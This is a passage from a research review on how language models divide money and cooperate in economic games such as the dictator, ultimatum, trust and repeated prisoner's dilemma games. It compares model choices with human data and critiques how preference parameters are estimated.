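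In the advice column, both Llama 4 models and both Mistral Small models recommended giving away little or nothing, which is correct for a client who wants as many points as possible. Phi 4, OLMo 2 and Mistral v0.3 told the same client to give away about half. These three models seem more likely to have had a fixed answer or misunderstood the game than to have acted out of concern for fairness, because the prompt had stated the client's goal.

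Some of the written rationales suggest that the models misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, and Gemma 3 made a minimal offer because it expected the other player to "accept something rather than nothing". That reasoning fits the ultimatum game, but here a rejection would not have reduced the model's own payoff. If these rationales can be trusted, the option to reject brought back the strategic reasoning that the dictator game is supposed to exclude. A tester could avoid this problem by giving the recipient no move.

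### How far the estimates exceed human values

Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to these offers, with a logit to allow for noise. They swap the usual letters and report logarithms, so the estimates here are converted to Fehr and Schmidt's notation. β (the dislike of being ahead) is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and runs from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2 among the others. The estimates of α (the dislike of being behind) run from 1.1 to 3.3. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its answers never varied. For people, Cook and colleagues cite average weights of about 0.42 and 0.49, from a meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi. They conclude that all the models with estimates except Maverick are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

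 It would be a surprise if these numbers were literally true. Fehr and Schmidt thought even a β of 1 very implausible, and the task had no option of throwing money away that could have revealed one. The estimates come from how tightly the offers cluster around half. As an offer rises towards half, utility changes at the rate 2β − 1, and beyond half it falls at the rate 1 + 2α. With a choice precision of λ, the probabilities of the different offers depend only on

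λ(2β − 1) and λ(1 + 2α)

These two quantities are not enough to determine the three unknowns, α, β and λ, so the data cannot show how large the weights are. Phi 4's published estimates are β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 3.2, but β = 0.90, α = 0.45 and λ = 7.8 would fit its offers equally well. If α is at least zero, however, β must be at least about 0.70 for each of the eight models other than Maverick and Gemma 3. That minimum is above both human figures, so the offers support the direction of the difference between these models and people, but not its size.

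### Hiding the game behind a trade or a rent cut

Cook and colleagues next disguised the game. In one version, the user has Japanese yen and can sell them to an acquaintance at a discount of p, or exchange them at full value if the acquaintance declines. The discount corresponds to the gift. In other versions, a currency trader sells to an institution, or a landlord may reduce a tenant's rent.

Most offers fell. In the yen version without a rationale, Phi 4 Reasoning suggested a discount of 16% and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus 13%. OLMo 2 suggested 39%, or 17% when the prompt asked for reasons. Offers from both Llama 4 models dropped to zero in the yen and currency-trading versions. Phi 4's offer stayed at 53% in the yen version, and Gemma 3's rose from zero to about 13% in the rent versions.

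Cook and colleagues relate the masks to social distance, since people give less to recipients who seem remote. Their data give little support for this, because replacing the acquaintance with a best friend changed the discount by at most about two percentage points in the five models they report. Based on the models' written reasoning, they also found that the masks seem to work partly by steering models away from the academic literature on these games.

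Custom may also matter. People don't expect to buy currency from an acquaintance at half price, but a modest rent reduction is ordinary. A model that repeated what is usual in each setting would produce most of these results, including Gemma 3's small rent cuts. If models do this, the low offers are no better evidence of a selfish preference than the even splits are of a fair one.

The masks also changed more than the description. The yen belong to the user, so a model that offered a generous discount would be giving away someone else's money. In one of the rent prompts, a tenant asks how large a reduction the landlord will offer, so the model has to predict the offer rather than choose it. Cook and colleagues also arrived at the masks through substantial trial and error, which tends to select masks that lower offers.

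Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of description more systematically, in the dictator game and six other tasks. They fitted a simple behavioural model to a language model's choices under some descriptions, then used it to predict choices under another description with identical payoffs. As a benchmark, they fitted the same behavioural model directly to choices under the new description. The transferred model often predicted worse than this benchmark. They tested GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the others.

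### Steering the split from inside

With open-weight models, a tester can also change the model's internal activity while it answers. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the model's internal activity for each. The difference between the two recordings is called a control vector. Adding it to the model's activity should make the model more self-interested, and subtracting it should make the model fairer.

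They built the vectors entirely from the currency-trading version of the game, then applied them to the ordinary dictator game. Adding the vector moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 moved towards an equal split. The two versions share little vocabulary, so the vector must capture something more general than the wording of one prompt. It may still represent obedience to an instruction to be fair, since such instructions produced it. The result also does not show that the same process causes equal splits when nobody has asked for fairness.

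### When equality and the larger total conflict

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) reran six of Charness and Rabin's binary choices. Unlike the standard dictator game, several of these make the dictator choose between equal payoffs and a larger total. In one of the six, the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave 700. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model each played every game 100 times at a temperature of 1. The first draft, from 2023, used GPT-3, and newer systems have since replaced these four models too, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

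People had disagreed in five of the six games, with between 27% and 78% choosing the option labelled "Left". Each model's choices were much more uniform. Llama 3 70B tended to choose the option that paid it more, while the other three tended to choose the one with the larger total payoff. If that reading is right, inequality aversion describes those three models poorly, though they could still split a fixed $100 evenly out of habit.

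A preference for the label "Right" could also explain these results. When Horton and colleagues told GPT-4o to care only about the total, it chose "Right" in five of the six games, so a model that always answered "Right" would look efficiency-minded in all but one. *General Social Agents* (2025) reran the same six games and found that its baseline model strongly favoured "Right" in nearly every one. Buchanan and Foster found similar label preferences in closed models. Their remedy, presenting each pair in both orders, would distinguish a concern for totals from a habit of answering "Right".

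### What a persona changes

Models usually follow persona prompts that state a preference outright. Horton and colleagues told models that they cared only about fairness, only about the total or only about their own payoff, and the models nearly always chose accordingly. The exceptions included Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, which did not follow the fairness instruction in a game where the equal option left both players with nothing. To imitate the human choices with GPT-4o, Horton and colleagues needed a mixture of 53% selfish personas, 37% that cared about the total and 10% that cared about fairness.

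A single word in the prompt can change how much a model gives away. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt, close to the 49.1% it gave when the prompt described it as generous. It gave 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish.

Descriptions of a person have much weaker effects on most models. Cook and colleagues took 60 fictional Americans from a data set published by Nvidia, with details such as age, occupation and home town, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The choice of persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models. Gemma 3 gave nothing without a persona and gave more with one. In other models, the persona mostly changed the justification. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant called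 Kathleen, it still offered 45%, and explained this as a practical balance that fit her professional values.

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) varied demographic details on a larger scale. The study first appeared in 2024 and tested GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and nine open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families. Each model played 10,000 games, each time with a random profile that included age, sex, education, income, race, occupation and a Myers-Briggs personality type. Both players started with the same sum, and the dictator received an extra stake to share, so giving away half of it made the payoffs equal. Ma discarded every game in which the model miscalculated the payoffs. This removed about 4% of GPT-4o's games and 95% of Qwen2.5 7B's, so the results for the smallest models rest on a few hundred unusual answers.

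Most models had two common answers, giving nothing and giving half, so the average for one of these models can be an amount it rarely gives. People also favour these amounts, but less exclusively. In Engel's meta-study, 36% of participants gave nothing, 17% gave half, 5% gave everything, and the rest gave amounts in between.

Ma then compared the direction of each detail's effect on giving with the usual direction in human studies. The directions matched for more education in six of the ten models, for being female in four, for being married in one and for age in none. Higher income raised giving in several Llama and Gemma models and lowered it in Qwen2.5 72B. For GPT-4o, no demographic detail or personality type had a statistically significant effect, although more than 9,500 usable games should have been enough to detect even fairly small effects.

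The situation affected the models' giving more than the profile did. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, and seven gave less when the rules also allowed them to take money. GPT-4o did both. When Ma asked GPT-4o to predict what a person with the given profile would do, instead of playing that person, four of the 14 factors had effects in the same direction as in humans, compared with two when it played the person.

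Ma takes these mismatches as evidence that giving a model a human identity does not make it behave like a human. They are a serious problem for simulating a population. But GPT-4o's split does not depend on the sex or income in its prompt, which may be an advantage for someone who wants a model to divide money on their behalf. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove bias could be one cause of this neutrality.

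### Newer closed models and the limits of an even split

The newest closed models in these experiments, from 2025, behave differently from one another. Polachek and colleagues found that four of their ten models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the generosity of the other four varied with the stake. Einwiller and colleagues found that most of their models split evenly, though the system prompt and wording affected the split.

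The SVO slider has six items with nine options each, which allow 531,441 combinations of answers. Saponara and colleagues assign a probability to each combination, then add up the probabilities of those that give the same angle to the nearest degree. This distribution distinguishes a model that nearly always scores about 20 degrees from one that is selfish in half its runs and prosocial in the rest.

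A tester can also change the price of giving. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half, a result originally interpreted as fairness. They added a factor that multiplied every donation. Suppose the dictator has $100 and the recipient receives m dollars for each dollar given. A model that always answers "half" gives $50 whatever m is. A model that equalizes payoffs gives 100/(1 + m) dollars, which is $25 when m is 3 and about $67 when m is 0.5. A model that maximizes the total payoff gives everything when m is 3 and nothing when m is 0.5.

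In the standard game, where m is 1, the first two models give $50 and the third might too. An even split in that game shows a default under a particular prompt, and several utility functions fit that default. Varying m rules some of them out, but a model that gave $50 at every value of m could be answering "half" out of habit or maximising the product of the two payoffs, which is always highest at $50.

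## Experiments in which another player can respond

A proposer in the ultimatum game gets nothing if the responder refuses, so an offer depends on what the proposer expects as well as on what it values. Let p(s) be the proposer's estimate of the chance that the responder accepts a share s. If a rejection is worth zero, the best offer maximises

p(s) · U(s)

Suppose a proposer with $100 cares only about money. It expects responders to accept $50 every time, $40 nine times in ten and $20 half the time. It would keep $50, $54 and $40 on average from these offers, so it offers $40. If it thought responders would accept $40 only eight times in ten, it would expect to keep $48 on average from that offer and would offer $50 instead. The new offer looks fair, but only the proposer's belief about responders has changed, and that belief may be wrong.

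Running the dictator game with the same model removes p(s). Comparing the two games also gives a prediction that holds for almost any preference over payoffs. A model that gives away $30 as a dictator prefers that gift to any smaller one, and the responder in the ultimatum game is no more likely to accept a smaller offer, so the model has no reason to offer less than $30 there. No fixed preference over payoffs explains a lower offer, although the risk of rejection can explain a higher one.

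### Ten models with and without a veto

Polachek and colleagues made this comparison with their ten models, five stakes and two levels of prior wealth (none or 493 rupees). They collected the answers between February 2025 and January 2026. The first two columns of figures below are simple averages over the five stakes, calculated from their results. The last two come from their regressions on ultimatum offers and are in percentage points.

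| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Effect of prior wealth | Effect of repeating "respond as if you are human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | −4.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | −3.7 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | −1.4 | +7.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | −1.3 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | −9.1 | +5.1 |
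| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | −14.9 | +15.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | −14.8 | +30.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | +1.0 | +3.4 |

Two of the model names are uncertain because the list of API identifiers in the same paper gives GPT-5 (August 2025) for the model called GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one called Opus 4.1.

Only the first five models offered more when the other player could reject the offer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so at every stake except the largest. Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictators, so nearly all of what they offered as proposers appears to be a response to the risk of rejection. GPT-5.1 gave about a third as a dictator and offered 11 points more when the other player could reject.

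Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models failed to distinguish the two games, but the prompts allow another explanation. Both prompts include the statement that the lowest offer leaves the model with the most money, and the ultimatum prompt adds a paragraph arguing that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. That argument may be why GPT-4 lowered its offer from 49% to 22%. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the veto with the effect of the argument. A cleaner test would change only the sentence about rejection.

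Polachek and colleagues copied an experiment in which larger stakes lowered Indian villagers' offers, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers also fell at every step, from 6% to nothing. Other models' offers changed erratically. Kimi K1.5 offered 19% of 2,000 rupees but 5% or less at every other stake, and Opus 4.1 offered 23%, then 37%, then 8% as the stakes rose over the three smallest amounts. Such jumps are hard to explain by a taste for fairness or a belief about responders.

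Prior wealth had no significant effect on the villagers, but it reduced the offers of nine models. An inequality-averse proposer who counted the 493 rupees should offer more, because it would be further ahead of the responder. A proposer worried about rejection might offer less, because it could better afford to lose the stake. The wealth effect therefore fits worry about rejection better than inequality aversion, although two of the models with the largest effects, GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, did not show the strategic pattern in the main comparison.

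The ordinary prompt opened with a request to act human, and one variant repeated that request near the end. The repetition added no information about the payoffs or the responder, yet Kimi's offers rose by 30 points and Opus 4.1's by 21. Sonnet 4.5's offers fell to exactly 30% every time.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning gives some idea of where its beliefs about responders came from. In one run with 20 rupees at stake, it wrote that people often reject offers below 20%, considered offers of 3, 4 and 6 rupees, and settled on 5. In another, it switched between 1, 5, 8 and 10, partly because it could not tell whether the user wanted a human answer or the one from game theory. If the written reasoning reflects how the model chose, its offer depended on a guess about which answer the experimenter wanted, as well as a guess about what the responder would accept.

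### Offers of more than half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found many offers above 50%, which look like the clearest sign of generosity a proposer can give. They tested six models, of which only GPT-5 mini was closed, with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to divide. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, each time in a fresh context.

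| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it said it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the model's behaviour into three modes. In "Spock mode" it keeps nearly everything as a proposer and accepts nearly any offer as a responder. In "human mode" it offers close to half and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode" it gives away considerably more than half.

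The modes reflect the situation more than the model, so an average over the conditions is a poor summary of any model's offers. Llama 3.3 offered over 90% when it played for itself against another AI, but about 72 percentage points less when it advised a person, after controlling for the stake and the type of responder. A human responder raised the distilled DeepSeek model's offers by 27 points and lowered Gemma's by 24. Each tenfold increase in the stake lowered offers by between 5 and 13 points in four models, raised Gemma's by 6 and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. Araujo and Uhlig found that these factors and their interactions accounted for at least 84% of the variation in offers in four of the six models.

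The models also had to give reasons, and the main reason they gave for very generous offers was the risk of rejection. Mistral, advising a person with $10 who faced an AI responder, recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to maximize the chance of a payoff above zero. When the models mentioned fairness, they most often described it as a way to get the offer accepted.

Offering $9 is a poor choice for a client who wants money. Even if the responder were certain to accept $9, keeping $1 would beat proposing an even split only if the even split would fail more than 80% of the time. Mistral's own demands as a responder averaged a little under half, which doesn't support that belief. Mistral may have been extremely cautious or badly wrong about the responder. It may also have produced the number and the explanation separately, and Araujo and Uhlig warn against treating the rationales as proof of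 how a model reached its offer. Some rationales contained errors, such as a claim that a one-shot game rewards tit-for-tat.

On any of these accounts, "altruistic" describes the size of the offer, not the motive. Caution, false beliefs and real concern for the responder could each produce an offer of 90%. Araujo and Uhlig think that training models to be polite and helpful is a plausible cause, but they did not test this. They also did not run the obvious check, a dictator condition, in which the responder cannot reject the offer. A model that offered $9 only to avoid rejection should offer less in that condition.

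Their estimates of lost income have a similar problem, because they can give nearly the same result for a proposer that offers too much and one that offers too little. They compared each proposer's payoff with the most it could have earned, assuming that people accept 25% and that an AI accepts the minimum the same model had named as a responder. Llama 3.3, playing for itself, lost 96% of the attainable amount against other AIs because it gave nearly everything away. The distilled DeepSeek model, advising a person who faced an AI, lost all of it because it offered about 10%, which was less than it would have accepted itself.

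### What responders refuse

A responder in a one-shot game needs no beliefs about the other player, who has already made the offer. That advantage holds only if the tester observes actual refusals. Araujo and Uhlig instead asked for the lowest acceptable share, so their thresholds are stated preferences. If s is that share, the formula α = s/(1 − 2s) and the averages in the table would give an α near zero for GPT-5 mini, about 0.13 for Llama 3.3 and about 7 for Mistral. The Mistral figure is fragile because a slightly higher threshold would make it infinite.

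Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used actual choices. They had Google's open-weight Gemma 7B play both roles with between 2 and 10 units to divide, running each configuration 100 times at a temperature of 1. They report an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542, and conclude that Gemma's choices show more aversion to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

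The estimate of α does not fit the behaviour they describe. They define the acceptance threshold as the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. For Gemma it was close to 1, which they take to mean that the model accepted any positive offer. The 1 here is one unit, not the whole sum. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 is 8 units behind, so

1 − 8α ≥ 0

and α can be at most 0.125. Zero fits equally well. With an α of 0.454, Gemma would have refused offers of 1 and 2 units out of 10 and started accepting at 3. The same single unit is a much larger share of a small sum: accepting 1 out of 3 shows only that α is no more than 1. Averaging over sums of different sizes could therefore inflate the figure, but the article does not show how Corazzini and colleagues got from the threshold to α.

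Their estimate of β has a different weakness. They derive it from the average offer, which the risk of rejection can raise. Gemma's aversion to being ahead (β) may still exceed its aversion to being behind (α), since its acceptances put α near zero, but the offers don't establish how large β is.

A more informative test changes how many points the responder gets for rejecting an offer. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), Bin Tareaf presented twelve open-weight models with nine offers ranging from 10 to 50 points out of 100. A responder who rejected an offer got nothing in one version, as usual, and 40 points in the other, where a responder who wants points should refuse anything below 40.

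Only one model, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold at 40 points. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds in the right direction and two in the wrong direction. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer under both rules, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

Bin Tareaf judges the thresholds against those of a responder who wants only points, which is stricter than necessary. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, an inequality-averse responder would dislike being 40 points ahead and might accept somewhat less than 40. But for any β below 1, refusing is more attractive than before, so the threshold should still rise. The models whose thresholds fell, and Qwen3 8B, also fail this weaker test.

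Gemma 2 9B refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where offers went as high as an even split. No value of α can account for refusing an even split, because the responder is not behind. Gemma 7B had accepted nearly everything, and Gemma 3's stated threshold was about 12%, so the three Gemma releases behaved quite differently as responders. Bin Tareaf also points out that an average rejection rate doesn't distinguish a selective responder from one that ignores the offer, so a tester needs the rate at each offer.

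### Trust in a single exchange

In the trust game, the receiver can choose without predicting what the sender will do, as long as the game ends with that choice. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in both roles. They used the public chat websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the exact versions are unknown, and all three systems are long out of date. Each player started with 12 points. The sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which were tripled, and the receiver could return any part of what it then held.

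All three chatbots sent about half of their points in the one-shot game, as did the 82 women in the human experiment used for comparison. But as receivers, the chatbots returned between 23% and 32% of the points they held, compared with 17% for people. If the sender passes on 8 points, the receiver holds 36, so at these rates a person would return about 6 points and a chatbot between 8 and 12. The average sender therefore lost money by trusting a person but roughly broke even or gained by trusting a chatbot.

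The 600 to 700 one-shot games per chatbot and persona came from only about twenty requests, in each of which the chatbot played 30 games against itself, so they provide less data than the same number of separate requests would. The same system also chose both sides' moves, so it is doubtful that the receiver was responding to another player.

The sender's choice still mixes trust with kindness, and two papers try to measure the sender's expectations directly. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimates how trustworthy 20 models, including members of the GPT-5 family and Grok 4.1 Fast, assume other people are before they have evidence, and successfully uses these assumptions to predict how the models reciprocate. *Social Priors* (2026) records the return a model expects alongside the amount it sends. When models had no record of the other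 player's behaviour, those from its "prosocial" training condition expected more money back than those from its "antisocial" condition, and they sent more to unfamiliar people and to users of AI assistants. Some of their apparent generosity may therefore have been optimism about the return. In a dictator version, where expectations play no part, the prosocial models still gave more on average to a user of an AI assistant, though the antisocial results varied considerably between training runs.

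### What repetition adds

A single exchange can show whether a model returns money, but not whether it treats a partner who has behaved well differently from one who has behaved badly. Ou and colleagues had the chatbots play six rounds with the same partner and measured how each move depended on the other player's last one. When a human receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the sender raised the next transfer by about 14 points. When the sender gave 10 points more, the receiver returned about 3 points more.

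ChatGPT-4 barely reacted in either role, with changes of 0.3 and 0.2 points. Claude's transfers fell slightly, by about 2 points, after a more generous return, whereas reciprocity would have raised them. The few reactions that did appear mostly changed when a die roll could end the game early. ChatGPT-4 returned 51% in the first round of the six-round game, compared with 34% for humans, so a chatbot could be very generous while showing hardly any reciprocity.

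Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), found nearly the opposite. They ran 1,224 ten-round games among GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing.

GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner programmed always to cooperate, scoring 80 points when it could have scored 100 by defecting. When another partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It scored 90 points, whereas returning to cooperation would have scored 72. A purely selfish player would also have defected against the partner that always cooperated, so the two results together look like unforgiving reciprocity, which neither would show alone.

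Changing what GPT-4 was told about its partner complicates this reading. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it began cooperating again after a defection. The second result fits Charness and Rabin's idea that people withdraw goodwill only from those who have misbehaved, since a mistake is not misbehaviour. The result also fits a model that responds to the remark about mistakes as a hint to forgive.

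Their other main game, the Battle of the Sexes, separates belief from action more clearly than any of the bargaining experiments. Two players each want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. When they matched, the player whose favourite was chosen got 10 points and the other got 7. When they didn't, both got nothing. People often take turns in this game. Paired with a partner that alternated between the options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round and scored 50 points, when taking turns would have earned it 85.

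This could reflect stubborn selfishness or a failure to notice the pattern. To find out, Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move. It predicted correctly from round 5 onwards as a player, and from round 3 as an observer of the same game, so it could form the belief but did not act on it. When they asked for the prediction immediately before the choice, GPT-4 began taking turns from round 5. In a test with 195 human partners, people coordinated more often with the prompted version and scored higher in this game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

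Affonso repeated this kind of test with newer models in 2026, pooling results from ten cooperation games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in either case. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

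Conditional cooperation can be selfish, since a good reputation can benefit a player in later rounds. The last round removes that motive. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a terminal value for the Claude models, something pursued for its own sake, but concedes that they may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. The frontier models also played each combination only once, against programmed opponents. Because some of those opponents always defect, even a model that only copied its partner's last move would cooperate less often in the last round than in the first.

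Defecting in the final round isn't necessarily strategic either. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always more profitable. Qwen3 32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. It seems to have reproduced the well-known pattern of last-round defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though the payoffs no longer rewarded it.

Changing partners is another way to remove the motive of reputation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open-weight models that their opponent would change between rounds. Several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in such conditions. Hope of a future reward can't explain this, but a habit of picking the cooperative option could.

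### Fixing what the model expects

Strategic games can reveal preferences that a one-sided split cannot. A dictator has nobody to punish and no past conduct to respond to, so the reciprocity term θ doesn't affect its choices. Inferring preferences from strategic games requires an assumption about what the model expects the other player to do, and in repeated games also about how far ahead the model plans.

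A tester can avoid some of these assumptions by using moves that end the game, such as a responder's refusal or a banker's return. When the model is the proposer, the tester can tell it how the responder will decide, for instance that a computer will accept any offer of at least 20%. A selfish proposer should then offer exactly 20%, and one with a β above 0.5 should still offer half. If a model's offer fell from 45% to 20% under this rule, it had offered the extra 25 points to avoid a refusal.

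Asking the model what it expects is a weaker safeguard, because the belief it reports may not be the one its choice depends on. GPT-4 correctly predicted what its alternating partner would do but did not act on the prediction. Stating the rule, in turn, helps only if the model takes it into account. Polachek and colleagues told every proposer that a responder who wanted money should accept any positive amount, and GPT-5.1 still offered 45%.

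## Comparisons with human players

A model's choices can resemble human choices in at least four ways. The model may give the same amount as people on average. Its answers may vary as widely as people's do. Its choices may change as people's do when the rules or payoffs change. A single choice may be hard to tell apart from that of a randomly drawn person. A model can resemble people in one of these ways but not the others.

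Suppose 60 of 100 people keep everything in a $100 dictator game and the other 40 give half. Model A always gives $20, and model B always gives nothing. In the last column of the table, a judge compares one choice by the player with one by a randomly drawn person and picks the one that is more common among people.

| Player | Average gift | Standard deviation | Average change needed to match people's answers | Player picked / tie / person picked |
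|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $20 | $24.50 | $0 | 24% / 52% / 24% |
| Model A | $20 | $0 | $24 | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| Model B | $0 | $0 | $20 | 40% / 60% / 0% |

Model A gives $20, which is exactly the human average, but it loses every comparison because nobody in the group gives that amount. Model B's average differs from the human one, yet it never loses because it always makes the most common choice. Neither model reproduces the spread of human choices. Even a model that matched the 60:40 split perfectly might keep to it when the recipient could reject the offer, whereas people would offer more.

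### The behavioural Turing test

Much of the later work builds on the comparison by Mei and colleagues, who tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models played the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games and a five-round prisoner's dilemma. They also played a "bomb risk" game, which measures attitudes to risk. In this game, a player earns money for each box opened but loses it all if one of those boxes holds a bomb.

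Of the 108,314 people in the comparison, 88,595 had played the games between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. They came from 59 countries and were mostly college and high-school students. The other 19,719 had only answered a personality questionnaire, which Mei and colleagues also gave to the models. GPT-4 scored fairly close to the human median on all five traits. On agreeableness, it scored higher than 32% of people and GPT-3.5 Turbo higher than 17%, although both models were more generous than most people in the games.

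Alan Turing's original test had a human judge, whom Mei and colleagues replaced with the calculation shown in the last column of the example. They drew one choice from the model's answers and one from the human data, then checked which was more common among people. They repeated this 10,000 times for each role. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| Role | GPT-4's choice more typical | Tie | Person's choice more typical |
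|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Ultimatum proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Ultimatum responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| Trust investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Trust banker | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Public goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Bomb risk | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |

Two random people would win equally often, so by this measure GPT-4's choices were more typical of people than a random person's were. GPT-3.5 Turbo won 30.0% of comparisons and lost 45.3%. GPT-4 failed clearly in two roles. As an investor, it usually sent about half its money, while people tended towards the extremes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds, compared with 45.1% for people. Defection was therefore more typical, so GPT-4 could win only when it defected and the person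 cooperated, in 0.083 × 0.451, or 3.7%, of comparisons.

The dictator game shows that passing the test can be weak evidence of humanlike behavior. GPT-4's even splits tied with the 20.6% of people who also gave half and lost to the 33.9% who made a more common choice, almost certainly giving nothing. A model that never gave anything would have done better, because it would never have lost. Mei and colleagues note in a footnote that a judge who also knew how the model usually chooses could identify a model that always makes the most common human choice, because people's choices vary.

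In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), human judges talked to a person and a machine and then had to say which was which. With suitable prompting, three AI systems passed at least half the time. The test measures imitation in short conversations, so a model could pass it and still divide money in ways that few people do.

Mei and colleagues also looked at how choices changed with the situation. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave $35 on average as a dictator and offered $45 as an ultimatum proposer. People also offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators. GPT-4 gave $50 in both roles. In the trust game, people returned a larger proportion of the money when the investor had sent more. GPT-4 did the reverse, typically returning two thirds of the tripled sum after smaller investments and half of it after an investment of $100. GPT-4 had won the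 comparison as a banker fairly easily, so a model can make typical choices in a game and still react to its stakes in the opposite way from people.

### Why an equal weight does not explain an even split

To summarise the choices in all the games, Mei and colleagues assumed that each player maximises a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A selfish player has b = 1, and a player who cares only about the total has b = 0.5. For each value of b they worked out the highest utility a player could expect against human partners, measured how far the actual choices fell short of it, and averaged the squared shortfalls over the games. The error was smallest at b = 0.5 for both models and at b = 0.6 for people. From this they concluded that the models act as if maximising an average of both payoffs.

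That function cannot explain GPT-4's behaviour as a dictator. If the dictator gives away s dollars out of 100 and b is 0.5, then

U = 0.5(100 − s) + 0.5s = 50

At b = 0.5, every possible gift in the dictator game is a perfect fit. The error plots show zero dictator error at that value for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and people, although people gave about half as much as GPT-4.

The same thing happens in two other roles. A banker also divides a fixed total. In the public goods game, each dollar contributed costs the contributor 50 cents and gives each partner 50 cents. These two amounts cancel because the function compares the player with only one partner. So in three of the eight roles, b = 0.5 fits perfectly whatever the player does, which pulls the overall estimate towards 0.5 regardless of a model's answers.

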